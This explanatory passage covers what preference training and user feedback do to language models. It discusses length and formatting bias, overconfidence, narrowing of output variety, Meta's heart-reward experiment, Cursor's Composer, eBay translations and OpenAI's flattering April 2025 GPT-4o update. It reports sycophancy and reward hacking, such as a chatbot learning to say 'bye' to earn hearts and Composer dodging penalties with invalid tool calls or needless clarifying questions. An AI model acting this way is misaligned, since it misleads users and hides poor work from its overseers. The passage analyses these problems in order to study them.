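| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Less familiar precise instructions (IFBench) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
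| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO's largest effect was on the chat score, which is already corrected for length. It also brought substantial gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The programming gain did not hold in the 7-billion-parameter version, where the score fell from 20.0 to 18.8 even though the chat score doubled.

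None of this directly shows what human judgement does, because models made the preference data. In many pairs, the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model was labelled "preferred" and the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family "rejected", without anyone comparing the two. GPT-4.1 judged other pairs. The resulting choices favour a stronger model's answers, which human raters may not always do.

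Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning makes the preference stage (DPO) unnecessary. They used the 7-billion-parameter Think model, which reasons at length before it answers, and averaged its scores over ten tests. The model scored 70.1 with supervised fine-tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. DPO therefore added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 points with it. These were single runs and the differences are modest, but the results suggest that the two stages mostly teach different things.

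Another experiment shows that comparisons can help when examples no longer do. An early version of the Think model averaged 70.3 after supervised fine-tuning. When the team trained it further to imitate the preferred answers, its average fell to 64.5, probably because it had already learned from better answers. Training it with DPO to favour the same preferred answers over much weaker rejected ones instead raised the average to 72.9. A mediocre answer can therefore be useful when it is paired with a worse one. The size of the contrast also matters. When the team had GPT-4.1 choose among answers from uniformly strong models, the data worked no better than an older set. Deliberately including bad answers raised the average by two points.

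More pairs didn't always help, either. Scores for chat and logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then began to decline, while a mathematics score was still rising. The developers therefore had to choose a stopping point that suited some abilities better than others.

### Instructions, tone and refusals

Better instruction-following is one of the main aims of preference training, but the result depends on the kind of instruction. Raters clearly found that InstructGPT did more of what they asked. The results are different for precise constraints, such as a word limit. In the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the IFEval score fell from 77.9 to 75.9 during DPO, then rose to 88.2 during reinforcement learning, where a program checked each constraint. A rater or judge who compares whole answers may well forgive one that runs ten words over the limit.

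Developers also want a civil tone. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but was not significantly less biased on standard tests. Models can also become too agreeable. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled after DPO.

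Human feedback is also meant to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but this can make their answers to harmless ones worse. A model that avoids all risk might tell the tenant to consult a lawyer and say nothing about ordinary wear. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a preference model trained on one set did much worse than chance at picking the better reply in the other. Training on both sets largely solved this, especially for larger models.

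They traced part of the difficulty to how they collected the data. In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, which then continued the conversation. Conversations collected this way explored bad behaviour thoroughly but were poorly suited to teaching good behaviour. Olmo 3's developers had more varied safety data, and about 27,000 of the Instruct model's 260,000 preference prompts came from safety datasets. Even so, DPO lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's safety score by about three points, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score barely changed.

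### Length and formatting

Preference-trained models tend to write more and to use more headings, lists and bold type. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, gives an example in *Beyond "Just Style"*. When asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, the 70-billion-parameter version of the model wrote four plain paragraphs after supervised fine-tuning. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), it gave similar information in a longer answer with numbered points and sections on applications and challenges, even though its developers had used a version of DPO that controls for length.

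The effect can be much larger without such controls. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, short factual questions. Its correct answers averaged about 10 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and about 29 after DPO.

Longer answers are mostly a side effect of training on human feedback, though the effect starts from a real human preference. Lambert points out that longer answers can seem more thorough and trustworthy to someone judging quickly. A reward model can then exaggerate this preference. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit also shortened the summary, other people still preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

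AI judges also favour long answers. Pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's has the same effect, because larger models write more. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered pairs, the preferred answer was more than 500 tokens longer. For chat and multi-turn conversations, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote much shorter answers and scored lower in mathematics, where working at length helps, but the developers almost always preferred it when they compared it with a model trained without this filter. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, possibly because shorter answers made better use of a fixed token limit.

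### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. These probabilities are internal to the model and may not match how sure its wording sounds. A deployer can use them to send low-probability answers to a person for checking.

Huang and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model 22,267 factual questions at each stage. They counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

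| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident answers became about three times as likely to be wrong (last column), and supervised fine-tuning contributed about as much to the increase as DPO did. Huang and colleagues stress that confident errors became nearly 14 times as common, but the last column is a fairer measure because confident correct answers also became almost four times as common.

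*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes miscalibration more directly to preference training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same data was well calibrated with supervised fine-tuning but not with DPO. However, the DPO pairs matched the correct label, as the preferred answer, with a random wrong label or, for some tasks, a blank, which is a much cruder contrast than a rater's choice between two plausible replies.

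DPO may make models overconfident because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, even when the model is already confident enough. When Huang and colleagues limited this gap, more tightly where the model was less certain, confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

Benchmarks and preference models can both reward overconfidence, though no developer intends this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A preference model can even score a wrong answer above an admission of ignorance. One of Anthropic's strongly preferred a detailed but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections to a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The researchers had written both replies as a test, and the preference model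 had been trained only on model-written text, so it may have been unusually easy to fool.

### Variety

If the housing charity asks a post-trained model for ten drafts of a letter, hoping for ten approaches, it may well get one approach in ten wordings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models by sampling 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and calculating how far apart the answers were in meaning. The Instruct model lost 38% of the base model's variety in meaning during supervised fine-tuning, another 23% during DPO and 5% during reinforcement learning, which left about a third. Vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more varied.

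The Think model ended up with a similar amount of variety, but it lost 62% during supervised fine-tuning and only 4% during DPO. Its fine-tuning examples came from just two teacher models. The loss during DPO therefore depends partly on how much variety is left by then, so learning from preferences doesn't reduce variety by a fixed amount. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety declined at every stage of the older 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, even among answers of similar length.

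Some of the lost variety is welcome, because a model that stops giving wrong answers will give fewer different ones. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by looking only at correct answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 38% of the lost variety on one programming test and 83% on tasks with precise instructions. In story writing, the Instruct and Think models lost 63% of the base model's variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Raters and judges compare one answer with another, so they can't penalise a model for telling everyone much the same story.

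### Is it "just style"?

Critics have long said that preference training is "just style", meaning that it changes how a model presents information but not its knowledge or abilities. The Tülu 3 example fits this view, since the two answers contained much the same information. Some of the field's early results fit it too. Lambert recalls that many small models had chat scores that rivalled GPT-4's but did not perform as well in general use. The developers of Alibaba's first Qwen models reported in 2023 that DPO improved human ratings and lowered benchmark scores.

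A broader version of the claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) reviews three kinds of evidence for it. Training on about 1,000 good examples can turn a base model into a capable assistant, as can adjusting less than 1% of its parameters, and sometimes a careful prompt works without any training.

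Lambert replies that style is part of what makes information useful. People buy a new book about familiar history because it tells the story well, and users liked the Llama 3 models partly because they were succinct and clever. By this argument, a tenant who understands the answer about the deposit benefits even if the base model already contained the same legal information. Lambert adds that preference training, done well, raises scores on tests of ability.

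The Olmo 3 results suggest that DPO can change more than a model's tone. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on competition problems nearly tripled during DPO, and a change of tone can't make a wrong answer right. But this doesn't show that the model acquired a new ability. The Instruct models started from the Think model's supervised stage, which at 7 billion parameters scored 94.4 on MATH. Further fine-tuning to give direct answers lowered the score to 65.1, and DPO raised it to 79.6. Much of the gain may therefore have come from restored access to an ability the model already had, helped by longer answers.

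*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that what matters is whether training makes behaviour already within the model's reach more likely or extends that reach. Any method might do either. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure reach by how much extra information, in the form of a computer program, someone would have to add to a model to get a given score from it. For base models, getting the best performance could take megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, the same performance took several orders of magnitude less. The base model in some sense already had the ability, but a user typing a question has no practical way to supply a gigabyte of adjustments. The measurements cover post-training as a whole, so they don't show how much of this reduction was due to preferences.

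Some evidence suggests that preference training can enable a model to solve problems it previously could not. If DPO only made the Think model more reliable, its advantage over the earlier version should shrink when both get many attempts at each problem, because the earlier version would eventually find the same solutions. On competition mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues found that the DPO model stayed ahead even with 32 attempts. That is still a small number, and the preferred answers came from a stronger model, so the DPO model may have learned skills from them that it would not have learned from human raters' choices. Factual knowledge changed much less. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, DPO added about three points on MMLU and about five on a test of obscure facts, most of which disappeared during reinforcement learning.

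## Can a model learn from the people who use it?

Paid raters supplied the preferences for InstructGPT, and other models supplied most of those for Olmo 3. A tenant who asks a model how to recover a deposit has a stake in the answer that a rater or judge model lacks, and knows better than anyone what the question was meant to achieve. Users also far outnumber raters, and they give feedback without pay while doing something else.

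Users give feedback in three forms. A reaction is a click on a heart or thumb icon. Behaviour is what the user does with an answer, such as keeping or deleting an edit, or asking the same thing again. A written follow-up is a message that comments on the model's last reply, such as "I meant the rules in Scotland."

Reactions are rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Written feedback is far more common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. Users retried a request with feedback in 26.5% of the messages, repeated one without feedback in 4.8%,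 and gave praise in 1.25%. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of user messages were retries with feedback.

| Form of feedback | How often it occurs | What it can tell a developer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | A heart on about 1 in 1,000 Meta AI messages | Somebody liked this reply | Why, and what everyone else thought |
| Behaviour | Nearly every suggestion in a code editor, since the user either keeps it or doesn't | Whether the user could work with the result | Whether the result was right, or just good enough for now |
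| Written follow-up | 26.5% of user messages in WildChat | What the user wanted changed | Whether other users would want the same change |

The WildChat figures are estimates. The class of renewed attempts includes messages from people who are just adding a detail they forgot the first time. Models also miss much of the feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled about 100 conversations by hand and then tested GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the one Jin and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

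### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs because people who gave hearts were the most likely to still be using Meta AI in their second week. This is only a correlation, and cheerful users may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

The team then trained a classifier, like the one described earlier for thumbs, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. The model had 8 billion parameters and took up to ten turns of the conversation as input. Of its million training examples, 10% had hearts, a hundred times the natural rate, because otherwise there would have been very few to learn from. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, although most people who are happy with a reply probably press nothing.

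The reaction model had two known weaknesses. It gave low scores to proper refusals, since users rarely like being refused, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues therefore expected it to improve only tone and style. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so this test couldn't show what would happen once a chatbot was trained to maximise the score.

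For that, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from annotators' judgements. The weight on the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
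|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A rise of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The other 998,720 prompts got no heart, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about whether those users were better or worse off. The helpfulness score, which also covers responses that got no heart, fell. It comes from a reward model rather than from people, but it is the only measure in the table meant to track whether the answers were useful.

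Han and colleagues randomised users but calculated significance as if every prompt were an independent trial, and one user can send many prompts. If some people press hearts often and others never do, a few people who press them often can shift a group's average by landing in it by chance. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per user and ρ is the correlation in hearts between prompts from the same user. The 9.7% result has a p-value of 0.034, and about 17% more variance would raise it above the conventional threshold of 0.05. With ten prompts per user, a ρ of 0.02 would be enough. The 28% result is much safer because it would stay significant until the variance was about nine times as large, which would take a ρ of nearly 0.9 with the same number of prompts.

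The replies changed mostly in tone. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The increase in "bye" is an example of reward hacking. People often give a heart to close a conversation on a good note, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one, so the policy learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes answered gibberish with "Bye! Take care" turn after turn. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at a weight of 0.1, but even there "bye" nearly tripled and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

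Saying goodbye early could also inflate the headline figure, which is the number of hearts per prompt. If conversations get shorter and each user gives as many hearts as before, the figure rises even though nobody likes the model more. Counting hearts per user would show whether this happened.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding the model for hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would allow it to say goodbye when the user expects it. OpenAI had a similar problem with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its GPT-4o update a few weeks before Meta's paper appeared.

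### Kept edits, clicks and stars

What people do with an answer can be a better guide to its quality than the rating they give it, especially when a bad answer causes them problems. A programmer who keeps a faulty edit, for example, will have to deal with the fault. Cursor relies on what programmers do with edits to train its Composer model in the five-hour cycle mentioned earlier.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues also use interactions with live users, because a simulation can reproduce the computer quite faithfully but not the person directing the work. Each training cycle turns billions of tokens of interactions with the current version into rewards. Short cycles keep the data almost fully on-policy, and older data would make over-optimisation more likely. Even so, the signal is noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress.

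In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Part of the reward came from edits, so the first figure partly measures what the training rewarded. Still, the test involved real users at work, and two different signs of their satisfaction improved.

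Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. One arose because the training pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. An invalid call therefore avoided the negative reward that a failed task normally brought, so training favoured invalid calls on tasks the model was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

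The other exploit was subtler. Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. This looked considerate, since programmers do want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward. Otherwise, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

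Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users won't tolerate it and each exploit becomes something like a bug report. That is plausible for exploits that annoy people. But it took monitoring to catch the clarifying questions, and a user who likes being consulted might never have complained.

A model can also learn by imitating the edits that users keep. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent did this for code completion, where a model suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. The software records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has moved on, and then collects the code between those two passages. Another model trims this code to a sensible length, and the completion model learns to produce it from the original context. Even a rejected suggestion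 yields a training example, because the programmer goes on to write the correct code.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The team kept changing its pipeline during that time, so this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an A/B test. The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. That could happen if the model made fewer or shorter suggestions, and the team did train it to suggest nothing when no code was needed. Dong and colleagues warn that the code people leave in a file may be a quick compromise rather than the best solution.

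*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) reports an older experiment at eBay that compared ratings with behaviour on the same website. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish and let shoppers rate each translation from one to five stars, which produced about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles, and their averages had essentially no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave one title for bean seeds an average of one star, while the experts gave it 4.66. Shoppers may have been rating the picture, the product or the purchase. But the experts hardly agreed with one another either, so part of the problem was that product titles are hard to rate, as they are often just strings of keywords.

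Using the stars as rewards didn't improve the translations. The system scored 28.19 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 28.38 before training. Replacing the real ratings with random ones also gave 28.19. A more elaborate method, which learned to predict the stars, raised the predicted rating, but BLEU stayed flat and a separate error measure got worse. Fine-tuning only on five-star translations raised BLEU to 34.35, but a random selection of the same size reached 34.16, so the system had benefited from seeing product titles, whatever their ratings.

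Clicks worked better. A shopper typed a search in Spanish, and eBay translated it into English to find products, then translated the products' titles into Spanish. If the shopper searched for a *candado* (a lock) and clicked a title that called it a *cerradura*, the training rewarded the model for using *candado*. The share of words in the titles that matched the search rose to 68%, compared with 63% for a system trained on the same titles without this reward. BLEU rose only from 34.39 to 34.52, so nearly all the benefit was in matching shoppers' vocabulary, which is useful on a search page.

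The eBay and Meta results are compatible. Meta showed that a model can learn to get a given reaction more often, and Kreutzer and colleagues showed at eBay that a rating can be unrelated to the quality it is supposed to measure.

### Learning from the next message

A developer can see from a thumbs-down on the deposit answer that something was wrong, and from the reply "I meant the rules in Scotland" what it was. There are two main ways to train on such a reply. One is to write a better answer, and the other is to work out which parts of the old answer the reply is evidence against.

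Jin and colleagues at Meta took the first route. Their method gives the model its original reply and the user's follow-up, then asks it to revise the reply. DPO then trains the model to prefer the revision to the original, so it learns to give the better answer straight away.

They also use a profile, a short description of a user's preferences that a model writes from that user's past conversations. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 60% seemed to want expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow, so no single style would suit everyone. During training, the model receives the profile along with the question. For requests that drew no feedback, the model writes 64 candidate replies, a reward model scores them using the profile, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies become a pair.

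To test this, Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had OpenAI's o3 judge its replies against ChatGPT's original replies to WildChat users. They told o3 to decide as the user would. A control version rewrote the same replies without access to the user's complaint.

| | Judged as the user would | General test (AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
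| Rewrites without the follow-up | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with the follow-up | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Users' follow-up messages seem to teach a model mainly about those users. Most of the improvement in the first column, about 14 of the 19.5 points, came without the follow-ups. Adding them contributed nearly six points there and almost nothing on the general test. Similarly, scoring candidates with a user profile raised the general result from 77.0% to 77.9%, but did much more for how well the replies suited individual users.

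The gains also depended on heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor material, including any rewrite that scored below the original. Without this step, the gain on the user-based test fell from about 23 points to 2.5.

Ten people also compared the trained models with the starting model, on 50 replies each, and preferred the trained ones 73% to 74% of the time. They stood in for the WildChat users, who never saw the new replies. In a separate test on mathematics and science problems, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users were simulated. They made remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", based on a dataset in which people had already marked the faulty steps. A real student who asks for help often can't find the faulty step.

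*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich, takes the other route and needs no rewrite. The model reads its old reply twice, once as it wrote it and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. For each token in the reply, the training signal is

log( probability with the follow-up in view / probability without it )

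The token becomes more likely in future if the value is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method is called self-distillation because the model acts as its own teacher. It needs no reward model or rater.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model gave the word "water" a probability of 0.60 when it wrote the reply, but gives it 0.03 with the objection in its context. The training signal for that word is log(0.03/0.60), or −3.0, which strongly discourages it. If "YES" goes from 0.70 to 0.77, its signal is +0.1, so the model learns to keep "YES" and drop the rest. A thumbs-down would have counted against every word equally. When the user's next message is unrelated to the reply, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email,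 the two probabilities are almost the same and the model learns almost nothing.

The team trained four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback. These are the results for two of them:

| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
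| Hard mathematics and coding prompts (ArenaHard) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained most on chat but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can interpret the follow-up reliably, which smaller models do less well. The choice of conversations also mattered. With a random sample of WildChat, the larger model still improved slightly on chat and instructions but fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on the hard prompts.

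These gains are modest, but they seem to come from the users rather than from copying GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the stronger models that wrote the replies in WildChat. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate those replies lowered its chat score from 37.9 to 18.9.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also report that a model adapted to a single user's preferences within about 50 exchanges, after which its replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences were reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. But a second language model played the user and also judged the results. This simulated user had fixed, simple preferences, such as for concise and casual replies, and it always wrote back. People are less consistent and often leave without replying. They can also give false feedback on purpose, which the method cannot by itself distinguish from honest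 feedback.

### A lesson for everyone, or for one user?

Liu and colleagues at New York University tested whether users' complaints make good training data, with mixed results. They fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on new replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote for WildChat conversations, some chosen at random and others containing complaints. For the conversations with complaints, GPT-4o-mini wrote one set of replies from the question alone and another from both the question and the complaint. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short, two-turn questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users.

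| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Conversations with complaints, complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on replies that took the user's complaint into account produced the best models on MT-Bench but the worst of the trained models on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. One explanation is that a complaint often contains a preference the user hadn't stated. For example, a user asks for a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis. Training on the improved plot teaches the model to guess at unstated preferences, which helps with vague questions but can hurt when a user has spelled out what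 to do.

Praise was also a doubtful sign of a good reply. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and Liu and colleagues found examples of users thanking the model for going along with improper requests. Training Vicuna with KTO to favour praised WildChat replies and avoid those that drew complaints lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 24.3.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is good and the evaluations are at fault. They had models revise 1,000 replies from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. A small model fixed it 26% of the time without the complaint and 53% with it. They then asked a strong AI judge to compare the two revisions in cases where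 only the one that used the complaint had solved the problem. The judge preferred the successful revision in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

This is a serious problem for studies that rely on AI judges, including Liu and colleagues' study. A model that can't find a mistake without help is also more likely to overlook it as a judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues confirmed this by planting errors in replies, such as a missing condition in a database command, so they knew which revision was right.

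The evidence from real conversations is weaker. An AI judge decided whether each revision had fixed the problem by checking it against the user's complaint, which favours revisions written with the complaint in view. The judge's verdicts also agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). More importantly, the experiment revised replies but didn't train a model on them, and training on a complaint that helps fix one reply may not improve replies to other users.

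In the same study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model check whether each complaint would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% would. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a fault in the recipe. Likewise, the tenant's "I meant the rules in Scotland" should change the next answer the tenant gets. If it changed the shared weights, the model might start quoting Scottish law to people in Wales. A better general lesson would be to ask users where they live, but the tenant's message didn't include that.

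So about half of this feedback belongs in a profile or memory entry, and about half could improve the model for everyone. Most of the positive results come from methods that sort the feedback. Jin and colleagues filtered their rewrites and added profiles. Kleine Buening and colleagues got better results from selected conversations than from random ones.

### When learning on the job decays

Most of these studies train a model once and test it. If a product keeps learning from its users, each version produces the conversations that train the next, and small errors may build up. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed this process over 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year, using small models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes.

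In the main experiments, the model shopped for products in a simulated online store. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near that level. When the model judged its own work after hearing what the user said, it improved at first and then declined. In the year-long runs, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, had returned to its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

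Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction. One version of this model counted thanks as approval. When a shopper whose assistant had bought nothing said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, it gave the attempt the highest score. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because they had trained on one to three such failures. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few reactions passed the check, so the assistant was learning from only about two attempts a day. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

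The results were worse when users couldn't see whether the assistant had succeeded. In a customer-service test, the assistant changed bookings and orders in a database that the customer never saw. Customers sincerely thanked the assistant after failures. The reader understood them correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2% in a month. Even training on true successes lowered the overall score from 23% to 13%, probably because most of the successes were airline tasks and the model got worse at the other tasks.

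All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers, including their politeness. The shopping task was also crude. The model learned almost nothing except to complete a purchase, and it counted as collapsed when it stopped buying. The decay may therefore be weak evidence about large commercial models. Cursor pools billions of tokens per update and tests each version before release, while Kongsilp's models trained on a handful of attempts a night with no such test. Cursor's users can also check its code by running it.

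But the tenant is more like the airline customer. If an answer about the deposit is clear and friendly but wrong, the tenant will probably still say thank you and close the chat. Kongsilp suggests learning from later events, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, instead of from what people say, because people don't return things out of politeness. For the tenant, that event would be the deposit arriving or failing to arrive some weeks later, and the chatbot's developer will have no record of it unless the tenant comes back to report it.

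## When does user approval make a model worse?

User approval can mislead when a correct answer is unwelcome, as well as when the user misses an error. A tenant may give a thumbs-down to a reply explaining that their case against a landlord is weak, and a thumbs-up to one that calls the landlord a crook. If a developer uses these ratings as a reward, training will favour the second kind of reply. OpenAI believes something like this contributed to the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

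### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that a user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that serves soggy cereal, and the new version replied that the plan had potential.

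Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The thumbs reward is a plausible cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the sycophancy it explains, because the company gives no reward weights and describes no experiment that removed one change at a time.

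The usual pre-release tests gave little warning. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its guidelines for the model. Some expert testers did say the model felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this candidate, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. But in the A/B test, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return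 to it daily.

OpenAI launched the update because of those positive signals, and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday, complaints and early usage had made the problem obvious, and the company withdrew the update. Chief executive Sam Altman said the version it restored, from late March, was also too flattering. Going back further would have undone gains in mathematics, science and coding.

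Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, which occurred throughout the spring and summer. Case reports can't show how these people would have fared without the chatbot, but they do show why OpenAI came to treat excessive agreement as a safety matter.

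### How a second reward tips the balance

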